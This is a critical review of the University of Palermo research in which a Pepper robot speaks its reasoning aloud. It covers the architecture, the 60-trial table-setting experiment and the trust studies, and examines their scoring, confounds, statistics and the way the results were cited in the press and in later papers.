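# The University of Palermo's experiments with a Pepper robot that talks to itself, and their effect on human trust

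## Why a robot was made to talk to itself, and how it does so

Inner speech is the silent talk people direct at themselves. Since 2020, researchers at the University of Palermo's RoboticsLab have programmed a robot to imitate it aloud while working with a person. They use Pepper, a small humanoid sold by SoftBank Robotics and used in dozens of laboratories. In one trial, a person setting a lunch table with Pepper tells it to place the napkin on the fork. Pepper has a stored etiquette rule that the napkin goes on the plate. It asks itself aloud, "What does the etiquette require?" A few sentences later it answers, "The position contravenes the etiquette! It has to stay on the plate!" It then asks the person, "Sorry, do you desire that?" The person says yes, and Pepper agrees and starts the movement.

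Pepper's inner speech is what it says to itself, although anyone in the room can hear it, and its outer speech is what it says to the person.

Arianna Pipitone, who works on computational models of language, and Antonio Chella, a roboticist, lead the work. They wrote *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020) with Famira Racy and the psychologist Alain Morin, both of Mount Royal University in Calgary. The paper describes a design for a robot that takes in its own sentences and builds on them. Pipitone and Chella then built a working system and tested it on table-setting in 60 trials, which they reported in *What robots want?* (2021). The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded both papers under one award.

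### Inner speech in people

The project draws on the work of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, who held that inner speech begins as conversation. A caregiver first talks a child through a task. Later the child does the task alone and gives itself instructions out loud, which psychologists call private speech. With age, this speech becomes silent. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a 2019 review of research on children's inner speech, describes how children come to direct themselves with words they first used to direct other people. According to Chella and colleagues, private speech peaks at three to four years of age, and most of it is silent by ten. Adults still use it when they are alone and looking for something or trying to concentrate.

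Vygotsky was arguing against John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who thought that inner speech was ordinary speech that had become quieter, first a whisper and then silent. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, report that Vygotsky disagreed because he thought speech changes in character as it becomes internal. In adults it can shrink to a word or two. Pepper talks to itself in whole sentences, so its speech looks more like a four-year-old's private speech than an adult's inner speech. For this reason the 2020 paper often writes "inner/private speech", while the later papers mostly call it inner speech.

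Morin linked talking to oneself with self-awareness, the ability to make oneself the object of one's own attention. He proposes several ways it could help. People can repeat to themselves what others have said about them, and accept or dispute it. They can work on a question such as "What did I just do?" as they would on any other problem. Putting a feeling into words also creates some distance from it, because someone who says "I feel sad" can examine the description as well as the sadness. A larger vocabulary allows finer observation, so someone who starts with "angry" and goes on to "disappointed" has learned more about what they feel.

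Several kinds of evidence link inner speech to self-awareness. In questionnaire studies, people who report more inner speech also score higher on measures of self-awareness. Patients who lose inner speech after a brain injury show deficits in self-awareness, and a region of the left frontal lobe that helps produce inner speech becomes more active when people reflect on themselves. These findings are a reason to try inner speech in a robot, but they come from people, who already have sensations and memories to put into words, so they give no reason to expect that sentences alone would make a robot self-aware.

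### What the team expected a robot to gain

One reason for making a robot talk to itself was the hope that it would perform better, as simulations from the 2000s had suggested it might. Luc Steels had artificial agents feed their own utterances back into the part of the program that interpreted speech, and the grammar they developed together became more complete. Robert Clowes and Anthony Morse gave agents a small neural network whose output words could return as inputs, and those agents mastered their task in fewer generations than agents without the loop. Chella and colleagues added that a robot able to monitor itself should adapt better when its surroundings change unexpectedly.

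The other hope concerned the person next to the robot, and explaining it requires three terms. Transparency is how far a person can trace why the robot did what it did. Pipitone and Chella took their definition from a 2017 UNESCO commission report on robot ethics, according to which a robot's decision path should be traceable and reproducible. Trust is a person's attitude that the robot will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something that is not human.

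*Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021) argues that a robot's partner understands it better when it reasons aloud, because the partner can hear its goals and plans. Talking to oneself is also very human, so the robot should seem more human, and earlier studies had found that people trust human-like machines more. When the robot makes a mistake, a partner who heard its reasoning can see where it went wrong and may forgive it sooner.

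This argument has weaknesses. Trust is useful when it matches what the machine can do, because people who trust too much rely on a machine that will fail them, and people who trust too little ignore one that works. Yet some of the studies that Geraci and colleagues cite found that people trusted a human-like interface more than a plainer one that was equally reliable. If inner speech works in the same way, it could raise trust without giving people better reason to trust the robot. Another study they cite found that children trusted a robot less, and saw it as less human, once it was open about its lack of human psychology. So transparency can reduce anthropomorphism, depending on what the robot discloses. Geraci and colleagues call their discussion "speculative", and at the time nobody had tested whether robot inner speech changes trust.

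### The 2020 architecture

A cognitive architecture is a program that organises memory, perception and action on the model of human thinking. Chella and colleagues based the central part of theirs on the British psychologist Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory. People who repeat a telephone number to themselves use what Baddeley called the phonological loop, in which an inner ear holds the sounds for a second or two and an inner voice repeats them before they fade. The Palermo design has the same two parts, but each pass through its loop can also add something from long-term memory.

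*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) gives the plainest account of the robot's inner speech cycle. Perception turns signals from the camera or microphone into word labels. Working memory looks up each label in declarative memory, a store of linked concepts, and retrieves related concepts. The robot speaks these one at a time, and each spoken thought returns to working memory as if it had come from outside. This rehearsal loop runs until no further concepts emerge.

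The 2020 paper illustrates the loop with a table that has fruit and cutlery on it. The camera picks out an apple, and perception generates the labels "apple", "round" and "green", which enter a queue with "apple" first. Long-term memory supplies a category, so the robot produces the phrase "apple is a fruit", which goes back into the loop. Oranges belong to the same category, so the next phrase is "orange is a fruit", which creates an expectation that an orange may be nearby. The robot searches the scene and finds one, and the label "orange" enters the loop. The next word is "knife", because the system has learned that fruit and cutlery tend to appear together, and the camera confirms that a knife is there.

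In these guesses, the step from apple to orange follows a rule that the programmers wrote by hand, while the step from fruit to knife comes from a small neural network trained on lists of objects that occur together. A phrase can return to the loop silently, or the robot can say it aloud and hear it, which lets a human partner follow along. The setup was deliberately simple, and its vision system could not handle ambiguous scenes.

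### The 2021 implementation

For the table-setting robot, Pipitone and Chella rebuilt the loop in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that scientists have long used to model human thinking. ACT-R stores facts as "chunks", small records with named slots. Its production rules are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match what is in the system's memory at that moment. A rule that fires can change a chunk, fetch another or issue a command such as "speak".

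The hearing module of ACT-R, the Audicon, receives two kinds of input. Google's speech recognition transcribes what the person says, and a program tags the parts of speech and drops words such as articles before the rest reaches the Audicon. The robot's own sentences return to the Audicon directly, marked as internal. The model first checks which kind of input has arrived, then treats external input as a request to interpret and internal input as a thought to answer. The Audicon holds each input for two seconds, a figure taken from Baddeley. A text-to-speech program speaks the robot's sentences aloud for the person, and the Robot Operating System (ROS), a standard set of software for controlling robots, moves the robot's arms.

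Much of the dialogue is stored in chunks that link one sentence to the next. Suppose someone tells the robot to pick up the table. One chunk rates that action as all risk and no benefit and contains the sentence "It is not possible to pick a table!" A second chunk links this to a decision to tell the person that the request makes no sense. The robot can then either apologize politely that the table is too heavy or say "It's a stupid action..." The choice depends on an activation value that ACT-R assigns to each chunk. All chunks start a session with the same activation. A chunk gains activation each time the system retrieves it and loses some over time, so the robot tends to stick to an approach it has already taken. Pipitone and Chella say that this simulates a robot keeping to the same "idea".

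### "Give me the napkin"

The simplest request in the 2021 experiment involves no conflict. The plate, knife and fork are already on the table, and the napkin is in a basket on a smaller table to Pepper's right. The person says, "Give me the napkin."

The Audicon registers two keywords, "give" and "napkin", and the system retrieves their meanings from declarative memory. The entry for "give" specifies the action "pick", because the robot must pick up an object before handing it over. Before anything moves, Pepper says, "I have to pick the napkin."

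The loop now runs on the robot's own words. Pepper asks itself, "Where is the napkin?", and the Audicon registers this as an internal sound. A production rule for "where" questions passes the question to declarative memory, which returns the sentence "I did not pick it before. I can pick it now!" and the identifier of a stored arm movement. Pepper speaks the sentence. The next rule produces "I'm trying to pick the napkin", and the one after that selects the right arm. A final rule triggers the movement through ROS as Pepper tells the person, rather than itself, that it is using its right arm. The loop stops when no rule issues another command to speak.

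Pepper took 29 seconds from the request to the start of the movement. With inner speech switched off, its standard routines took five seconds for the same request. The person judged the robot's behaviour traceable both times. Pipitone and Chella accept that inner speech takes time and adds little when a request is this easy; the argument for it depends on requests that go wrong.

The example shows how closely Pepper's speech and actions are tied. The rule that answers "Where is the napkin?" retrieves the next sentence and the movement in one step. In the exchange over the fork, the rule that fires on the person's "yes" both retrieves Pepper's reply and raises the benefit value of the forbidden placement. While the loop is running, then, the inner speech is part of the decision process, and a listener hears steps that the program really takes. A commentary added afterwards could describe a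 decision that another program had made for other reasons. Pipitone and Chella wrote the sentences, so "It's a stupid action..." shows which chunk the system retrieved but isn't evidence that Pepper holds an opinion. Speech and action were less closely tied in the 2023 trust study, which used a simplified version with fixed sentences for fixed events.

### Limits of the system, and the question of consciousness

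Pipitone and Chella acknowledge that the system is small. It accepts only commands made of a verb, an object and a location, and its vocabulary for the task covers six utensils, seven actions and eight positions. Unlike the 2020 design, it has no vision, so when Pepper asks itself where the napkin is, the answer comes from a fact that the programmers entered before the trial. The designer fixes what the robot knows, and it cannot learn or form new concepts by talking to itself, though Pipitone and Chella hope that a later robot might.

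Chella and colleagues distinguish awareness as experience, which involves sensations and images "from within", from awareness as self-monitoring. They aim to build the second. In their example, the robot watches its own arm through the camera, checks the motor sensors, and produces "my arm is moving" where it would otherwise have produced "arm is moving". They call this "a simple form of self-awareness", and the example supports that claim in the monitoring sense, because the program identifies the arm as the robot's and reports on it. They also predict that the finished components "will replicate self-awareness via inner speech in robots". This is a stronger claim, since they list abilities that the design still lacks, such as comparing oneself with others and attributing mental states to them.

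The 2021 paper describes the system as "an essential step toward a robot model of self-consciousness", which claims only progress toward a future model. Chella made a bolder statement to the Italian news agency ANSA in *Italy has produced the first robot in ...* (2021): "We'd like to show that robots are machines able to think." If thinking means retrieving a relevant fact, stating it and using it to choose the next step, Pepper does a little of it. These results are not evidence either way about whether the robot experiences anything.

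Inner speech has also been applied to the mirror test, a classic test of self-recognition in animals and infants. In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) had a robot use inner speech to reason through symbolic labels and infer whether the robot in the mirror was itself. Earlier methods had compared the robot's movements with its camera images.

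## The 2021 table-setting experiment

Pipitone and Chella ran the table-setting experiment to find out whether Pepper completes more requests when it talks to itself, and whether its partner can understand it better. The only participant faced the robot across the table, and the team glued plastic cutlery to sponges so that Pepper could handle it. The participant made 30 requests with inner speech switched on and the same 30 with it switched off, for a total of 60 trials.

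The team set up a conflict in 20 of each 30 trials. In some, the request broke the etiquette for an informal place setting, which Pepper had in memory (the napkin goes on the plate and the fork to its left). In others, the person asked for something that was already on the table. The remaining conflicts were malfunctions, such as an overheated arm or a dead battery.

The team wrote the requests in advance to fit Pepper's grammar and simulated the malfunctions by entering them in the program as facts. Pepper also started each trial with a correct list of what was on the table. The experiment therefore tested how Pepper handled a conflict when it already had the facts to detect it, not whether it could detect one in a real dining room.

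### What the team measured

A trial counts as a success if Pepper starts the movement routine for the request without breaking a rule. Pipitone and Chella call the success rate the robustness indicator. A trial is still a success if Pepper then drops the fork, because they consider a weak grip unrelated to inner speech. This helps isolate the robot's reasoning, but the success rate doesn't show how often a utensil ended up in the right place.

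The program also recorded two durations. Conflict time runs from when a rule for handling a conflict fires to when the program moves on to another kind of rule. Launch time runs from when the program detects the person's voice to when it calls the movement routine. For each trial, the participant also answered true or false to whether the robot's decision was transparent.

Pipitone and Chella connect these measures to two documents, which they describe as international standards. The first is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people. They say it requires a robot always to decide within a threshold time whether or not to act. The second, the source of their transparency requirement, is a 2017 report on robot ethics by COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology.

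The connection to ISO/TS 15066 is loose, because that document is mainly about keeping people safe. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014), written while the specification was still in development, describes hazard identification and risk assessment as central to it. The two time requirements closely match a pair in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), which Webster, Western and colleagues wrote for a robot that hands parts to a person, drawing on ISO/TS 15066 and two other standards. Webster and colleagues also set success targets of 95% of handovers for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory. Pipitone and Chella cite this work but set no success target and never give a value for the time threshold in the requirements.

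COMEST's report is ethical guidance, not a technical standard. Its Latvian edition, UNESCO's *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017), describes traceability as being able to find out the causes of everything a robot did or failed to do. Riek and Howard (2014) call for something similar in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, so that courts can reconstruct a robot's decisions in a dispute. A participant's verdict of "true" is weaker evidence than either document calls for. It shows that the participant felt able to follow the robot, but nobody checked whether they could correctly explain why it had acted.

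### "Place the napkin on the fork"

When asked to place the napkin on the fork, Pepper picks out four keywords ("place", "napkin", "on", "fork") and searches its memory for a matching etiquette rule. It finds none, so it talks about etiquette and asks the person to confirm the request.

The programmers chose both the benefit value, which the person's "yes" raises, and the risk value stored with it. For a similar breach, putting the napkin directly on the table, they set the risk at 0.8 and the benefit at 0.2.

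The conflict took 56 seconds to resolve, and Pepper started the movement 67 seconds after the request. Pipitone and Chella recorded the trial as a success, and the participant judged it transparent.

With inner speech off, Pepper detected the same mismatch through its standard routines but did not ask about it. Pipitone and Chella say that by default the robot either does nothing or places the napkin on the fork anyway, and that the trial fails either way. They recorded a time of 13 seconds, and the participant judged the trial not transparent.

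The scoring is inconsistent. By the paper's definition, a trial fails if the robot breaks a rule. Yet when Pepper sets out to put the napkin on the fork, the trial counts as a success if a conversation came first and as a failure otherwise. Pipitone and Chella's definition makes no exception for the person's consent, although one could reasonably argue that etiquette does, as between a host and a helpful guest. Allowing that exception favours the version of the robot that can ask for consent.

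### "Pick the fork"

In this trial, the fork is already on the table, along with the plate and a glass. With inner speech on, Pepper says aloud that the fork is already there and asks itself, "Mmmm, is my knowledge wrong?" After a few more sentences to itself, it tells the person that the fork is on the table and asks, "What do you really want?" The person replies, "Give me the glass."

The conflict took 46 seconds and the launch time was 58 seconds. The trial counted as a success, and the participant judged it transparent. With inner speech off, Pepper stopped after five seconds and explained why it could not perform the action. That trial failed, and the participant judged it not transparent despite the explanation.

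The success is again debatable. The definition requires the robot to carry out the original request, and Pepper never picked up the fork. It succeeded at a second request, which the person made only because Pepper had invited one. In the paper's supplement, Pipitone and Chella list the objects on the table at the start of each trial, and the list for this trial includes the glass. "Give me the glass" should therefore have caused the same conflict as "Pick the fork", and they do not explain why it didn't.

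### Results

Across all 60 trials, Pepper did better with inner speech on both success and transparency, and it was much slower.

| Measure | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 (0.867) | 18 of 30 (0.6) |
| Trials judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Mean conflict time | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Mean launch time | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

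The conflict times are hard to interpret. The program starts and stops the conflict clock when certain inner-speech rules fire, and those rules do not run when inner speech is off, so the figure of 0.7 seconds does not mean that the silent robot settled conflicts quickly. Both silent conflict trials described above have a conflict time of zero, and Pipitone and Chella do not say where the 0.7 seconds comes from. According to their formula, the 47 seconds is an average over all 30 trials, including the ten without conflict. The average over the 20 conflict trials alone would be about 70 seconds.

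Even if Pepper completed all ten silent trials that had no conflict, the success figures mean it also completed at least eight that had one. This is hard to reconcile with Pipitone and Chella's statement that the robot's default behaviour "does not allow the ending of task" when there is no inner dialogue. They do not break the results down by type of conflict, which would have helped explain the discrepancy.

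Malfunctions are the least clear case, because the paper doesn't describe any malfunction trial in detail. The supplement says that if Pepper needs to use an arm that has overheated, it uses inner speech to recognise the problem and then warns its partner that it cannot finish the task. That behaviour is useful, but it would count as a failure under the paper's definition.

### Does inner speech explain the difference?

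The main problem with the comparison is that the two versions of Pepper differ in more than self-talk. In both conflict trials above, the talking robot got past the difficulty by asking the person a question, but the silent robot never asked one. A robot that silently noticed the conflict and then said, "The fork is already on the table, would you like something else?" might have completed just as many requests, and in a few seconds. The team did not test such a robot, so they cannot separate the effect of self-talk from the effect of asking for clarification.

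In Pipitone and Chella's system, inner speech produces the question, which shows that it is one way of getting a robot to ask. But a programmer could also write a single rule that asks the question whenever a request conflicts with the etiquette. The team did not test whether the person needed to hear the reasoning, which would have required running the full loop with the loudspeaker off until it reached the question.

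The talking robot succeeded in eight more trials than the other version, but this lead may also depend on the scoring. If at least eight of its successes came from breaking etiquette with permission or from carrying out a different request, a strict reading of the definition of success would erase the lead. Pipitone and Chella publish only part of the trial list, so readers cannot work out the strict score.

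The team also adjusted the talking version before the experiment. Following a method from Webster and colleagues, they ran it 70 times in simulation and 20 times on the real robot, and changed it until the results were similar. It succeeded in 87.1% of the simulations and 90% of the real runs, close to its 86.7% success rate in the main experiment. These similar rates are good evidence that the program behaved consistently. But Pipitone and Chella describe no similar work on the silent version, so they may have compared a tuned system with an untuned one.

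The result for transparency is stronger. The participant judged 28 trials transparent with inner speech and 12 without. Failures alone don't explain the difference, because the silent robot succeeded 18 times, so the participant must have found at least six of its successes hard to trace. The result is also less surprising, since a person who has just heard a robot explain its steps is likely to say that they could follow them. Pipitone and Chella call this result "obvious".

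Both findings come from one participant. Pipitone and Chella do not say who this person was or whether they knew what the researchers hoped to find, and the participant could hear at once which version of the robot they were working with. Someone less patient, or less interested in robots, might have given different verdicts. The 60 trials show how this person responded, but they are little evidence about people in general. The paper reports no statistical test, and a test on these trials would not have shown how anyone else would react.

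The experiment shows that the system works on a real robot, and that its rules can lead to a conversation and then an action when a request would otherwise have stalled. This is a fair result for a first demonstration, but it does not establish that robots in general cooperate better when they talk to themselves.

### The cost in time

On average, Pepper took almost 15 times as long to start moving when it talked to itself. Pipitone and Chella accept that this could be a weakness but argue that the extra time "is not downtime", because the partner spends it listening to the robot or answering its questions.

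Whether the extra time was worthwhile depended on the request. In the fork trials, the person learned something from the conversation and had a chance to change the outcome. The extra time gained nothing for "Give me the napkin", which the silent robot handled just as well. Chella has said that self-talk would be annoying for simple commands. The robot could avoid most of the delay on easy requests by staying silent until it detected a conflict, but the team did not try this in the experiment.

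### The press coverage

The paper came out on 21 April 2021, and the publicity emphasized trust more than the paper did. Progressive Charlestown's *Is your robot nuts?* (2021), a repost of the press release, quotes Chella as saying that if people could hear what robots are thinking, "the robot might be more trustworthy". Chella told ANSA about "creating the right level of trust". The Next Web put trust in its headline, *Pepper the robot has been talking to itself to gain your trust* (2021).

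The experiment did not measure trust. The participant did not fill in a trust questionnaire or make any choice that depended on trusting the robot. Chella's "might" is a reasonable prediction, because people who can follow a robot's decisions may well come to trust it more. They may also discover that the robot reasons badly and trust it less.

News reports also changed other details. The Next Web reported that the researchers had asked "people" to set a table with Pepper, but there was only one participant. ANSA's story said that the robot learns new things as children do and arouses empathy in humans, but this system could not learn new concepts and nobody measured empathy.

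Pipitone and Chella claimed that Pepper met the international requirements for collaborative robots more often with inner speech than without it. Courthouse News wrote that Pepper "outperformed" those requirements, but the paper gave no target for success or time limit that Pepper could have outperformed. That September, the Palermo group addressed trust as a separate research question in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021).

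## Does hearing the robot think make people trust it more?

Two days after the table-setting paper came out, Geraci and colleagues published their prediction that inner speech would raise trust by making a robot easier to understand and making it seem more human. They also expected self-talk to improve the robot's performance, which would give people another reason to trust it. They thought people would forgive such a robot's mistakes sooner, citing Kim and Hinds (2006), who found that people blamed a robot less when it explained its unexpected behaviour during an assembly task.

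The Palermo group used one experimental set-up to test the effect on trust and published two reports on it. The preliminary report, from September 2021, covers only people who heard the robot's inner speech. The controlled study, published online in May 2023 and in a 2024 journal issue, also includes people who did not hear it.

### A table on a tablet

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the team replaced the real table with a picture of one on a 15-inch tablet. Participants could drag the utensils onto a virtual tablecloth themselves or choose a request from a list, such as "Place the fork at the right", and Pepper would move the picture of the fork. Black dots marked the correct positions, so participants only had to decide which utensil went on which dot. They did not see the etiquette rules until the end, because the team wanted them to question their own knowledge and perhaps let Pepper's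 words influence them. Pepper ended the session after about 15 minutes.

Pipitone and colleagues say that using a virtual table "did not affect the experimental results". They did not run the experiment with a real table, so they could not check this.

The program was much simpler than the ACT-R system. Each event on the tablet, such as touching the plate or letting go of it, had a number linked to a stored sentence. After Pepper spoke that sentence, the program looked up the next one. Every participant who did the same thing therefore heard the same words, which is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but the researchers had written Pepper's reasons in advance.

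In the team's example, a participant called Bill asks for the knife, a picture on a screen, to go to the left of the plate, although it belongs on the right. Pepper tells itself that Bill either doesn't know the rule or "wants to test me". It then asks Bill whether he really wants to break the rule. If he says yes, Pepper says to itself, "I don't want to disappoint him...", and agrees. If he says no, Pepper says to itself that knives are dangerous, then adds that a knife can't hurt a robot.

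Participants could tell whether Pepper was talking to itself or to them. When it talked to itself, it kept still, its voice took on a double effect, and the lights in its eyes and shoulders turned rainbow-coloured. When it talked to the participant, it gestured and spoke in its normal voice, and its lights were white.

The control group's robot used only outer speech, which was short, formal and factual. The design gave both groups the same outer speech, so control participants who made Bill's request should also have heard Pepper ask whether they meant it. This improves on the 60-trial experiment, in which only the robot with inner speech asked questions.

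### The questionnaires

Participants filled in questionnaires online before meeting Pepper and again 15 days later, after the session. To measure how much they trusted the robot, the team used a short version of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction), with 15 items each scored from 0 to 100.

The Godspeed questionnaire, one of the most widely used in robotics, measures people's impressions of a robot. It has 24 pairs of opposite adjectives, and the person marks a point from 1 to 5 between the two words in each pair. The answers give five scores: anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive the robot seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety.

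The Self-Talk Scale measures how often participants talk to themselves, for example to criticise or encourage themselves. Its 16 items give a total score between 0 and 64. The team used it only before the session, to find out whether people who talk to themselves a lot respond more strongly to a robot that does the same.

None of these questionnaires measures transparency, so the studies could show whether trust rose and whether Pepper seemed more human, but not whether participants understood the robot better. Better understanding was one of the two routes to trust that Geraci and colleagues had proposed.

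### The preliminary study

The team recruited 27 volunteers through social networks, and all of them heard the robot's inner speech. The pandemic had slowed the work, and the team had not yet recruited a control group. Average trust rose about three points, from 65.70 to 68.91 out of 100.

To test whether such a change could be due to chance, the team used a t-test, which divides the average change by the uncertainty in it. With 27 people, the resulting t-value has to reach about 2.06 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Trust only just reached that threshold, with a t-value of 2.06. The gains in anthropomorphism (4.20) and animacy (4.43) were much clearer. Perceived intelligence also rose (2.47), but perceived safety hardly changed.

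The team wrongly marked the rise in likeability as significant. Its t value was 1.40, well short of the threshold, and a difference at least that large would turn up about 17% of the time if nothing had really changed.

The abstract of *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* presents the results as "suggesting that robot's inner speech influences human trust". But in the conclusion, the team accepts that, without a control group, they cannot tell whether trust rose because of the inner speech or simply because people had met the robot.

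### The controlled study

The final sample had 51 people, most of them engineering and psychology students at the University of Palermo. None had ever seen a robot in person. Trust rose by almost nine points in the group of 33 who heard inner speech, and by almost the same amount in the control group of 18.

Pipitone and colleagues report the following average scores before and after the session. The p value in the last column is the probability of seeing a difference between the groups' changes at least this large if inner speech had no effect.

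| Measure | With inner speech (33 people) | Without inner speech (18 people) | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 65.58 → 74.48 | 67.78 → 76.41 | 0.94 |
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 2.67 → 3.28 | 2.78 → 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 3.20 → 3.76 | 3.46 → 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.07 → 4.29 | 4.03 → 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.89 → 4.18 | 4.16 → 4.02 | 0.04 |
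| Perceived safety (1–5) | 3.91 → 3.97 | 3.98 → 3.98 | 0.81 |

The prediction about trust failed. Pipitone and colleagues write that inner speech "does not play a specific role in improving users' trust". Scores for animacy and perceived intelligence rose significantly more with inner speech than without it, but the anthropomorphism score did not, although it had risen clearly in the preliminary study. How much participants talked to themselves in everyday life made no difference to any of the six results.

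The study was too small to show that inner speech has no effect on trust. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains runs from about six points in favour of the control robot to about six and a half points in favour of inner speech. A large benefit is unlikely in this task, but the study could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points.

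### How solid are the two positive results?

The study measured six outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. If inner speech had no effect and the six measures were independent, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 would still be about one in four. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083. Neither animacy (p = 0.02) nor perceived intelligence (p = 0.04) meets that threshold. The correction is strict, and both effects may be real, but they would need to be replicated.

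The groups also differed from the start. The average age was 26.8 in the inner speech group and 21.8 in the control group. Women made up about half of the inner speech group but only 5 of the 18 controls. Pipitone and colleagues say the control group was smaller because "many" people dropped out of it after the first questionnaire, but they don't say how many left or why. If those who stayed were keener on robots than those who left, the control group was no longer a fair comparison.

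On the first questionnaire, before anyone had met Pepper, the control group rated it 0.26 points higher for animacy and 0.27 higher for intelligence than the inner speech group did. Afterwards, the inner speech group's ratings were higher by 0.25 and 0.16. So about half of that group's relative gain in animacy, and more than half in intelligence, closed a gap that existed before the experiment. Groups that start unusually low or high tend to move back towards the average when they answer again, which could account for part of the result.

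It is also unclear what the participants were responding to, because inner speech in this study meant more talk, informal language, opinions, jokes, a strange voice and coloured lights. Pipitone and colleagues credit Pepper's "ironic and sarcastic comments" with making it seem more animated and intelligent. They also suggest that hearing Pepper's inner speech helped people form an idea of how it works. A control robot that made the same jokes directly to the participant would have helped separate these explanations.

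### A discrepancy in the trust scores

The trust scores in the two reports are incompatible if the preliminary report's 27 participants are among the 33 people in the final inner speech group. That overlap is a natural assumption, because the preliminary report describes its participants as the experimental group of a study still in progress. The averages for the five Godspeed scores are compatible with it.

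An average of 68.91 for 27 people gives a total of about 1,861 points, and an average of 74.48 for 33 people gives about 2,458. The six people added later would therefore have to have scored about 597 points between them, an average of about 99.5 on a scale that ends at 100. Before the session, the same six would have averaged about 65.

Even six such enthusiasts would not solve the problem, because the standard deviation for the whole group would then be at least 13.5, and the published figure is 10.16. If the assumption is right, the published figures cannot all be correct.

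Neither report explains the discrepancy. The team may have replaced some of the original participants, scored the trust questionnaire differently the second time, or made an error in one of the reports. If the scoring changed for everyone, the comparison between the groups might still hold. But if the inner speech group's true average was closer to the earlier 68.91, and the control group's figure is correct, people gained more trust in the robot that did not talk to itself.

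Pipitone and colleagues say that they assigned participants to groups at random. But 27 people had already completed the inner speech condition when the preliminary report described the control group as "yet to be recruited". If those 27 are in the final sample, they were not randomly assigned.

### Why trust might not have differed

Pipitone and colleagues offer two explanations for the result, one of which is novelty. Meeting a humanoid robot for the first time may have impressed people so much that they paid little attention to a smaller difference in how it talked. This fits the similar rise in both groups. Novelty also affects how to interpret that rise, because the first questionnaire recorded what people expected of a robot they had never met, and the second recorded their opinion after working with one.

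Their other explanation is that the task carried no risk. By the definition the team uses, trust involves uncertainty and vulnerability, and participants had little to lose if a picture of a fork was misplaced. The team suggests adding a competitive element to a future task. The planned conflicts came from participants' requests, which either broke the etiquette or concerned an object already on the table, so the study did not test whether hearing a robot's reasoning helps people forgive its mistakes.

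Both explanations are reasonable, but the team proposed them after seeing the result and has not tested them here. The outer speech may also have been enough already. Someone who has heard Pepper ask whether they really want to break the rule for the knife knows what the problem is and can decide what to do. Hearing that Pepper doesn't want to disappoint them adds little to help them judge whether to rely on it.

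More trust would not necessarily have been a good result. Pipitone and colleagues warn that "misplaced" trust can have catastrophic consequences, and Geraci and colleagues give a plane crash as an example. Neither trust study compared people's trust in Pepper with how reliable it was. If the scripted remarks did make Pepper seem more intelligent, they raised people's opinion of its abilities without making it any better at setting the table.

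### How later papers cite the result

Several later texts nevertheless describe increased trust as an established finding. *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, a post on a Springer Nature website about the group's 2025 care study, says without a reference that "people tend to trust the robot more" when it uses inner speech. In the abstract of *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design*, Pipitone, Chella and De Caro (2026) write that inner speech "enhances transparency and trust".

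In *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2026) write that previous studies have shown that inner speech can enhance trust, and cite the 60-trial experiment and the preliminary trust study. But the 60-trial experiment did not measure trust, and the preliminary study had no control group. Elsewhere they cite the controlled study, but only to support their point that setting a lunch table is a low-stakes task, and they do not mention that it found no difference in trust.

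Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella (2026), in *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion*, also write that earlier studies have shown an improvement in trust. They cite the 60-trial experiment and the article by Geraci and colleagues, which contains no data. They later say the controlled study "demonstrated" that inner speech significantly influences perceptions of trust and anthropomorphism. The p values in that study were 0.94 for trust and 0.11 for anthropomorphism.

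## Later studies in care, surgery, diet and emotion

One explanation the Palermo group gave for finding no effect on trust was that a misplaced fork does no harm. Two of its later studies use tasks in which a mistake could matter more: setting a place for someone with dementia and laying out instruments for an operation. In two others the robot has simulated emotions, and in another it gives dietary advice.

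### Care: a place for someone with dementia

Phronesis, or practical wisdom, is Aristotle's term for the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, considering the well-being of the people involved. In *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot that talks to itself can encourage phronesis in the person working with it.

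Participants played a virtual game in which they helped a robot set the table for an important lunch at a nursing home. Each participant set a place for a resident with Alzheimer's disease, while the robot set a place for a diner without special needs. One group heard the robot's inner speech, and a control group worked with a robot that had none. Both groups then filled in a questionnaire.

According to *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, people who heard the robot's inner speech were more aware of which choices suited the resident and showed more empathy, even if they had no experience of caring for anyone. The post gives no scores for these gains and calls the results preliminary.

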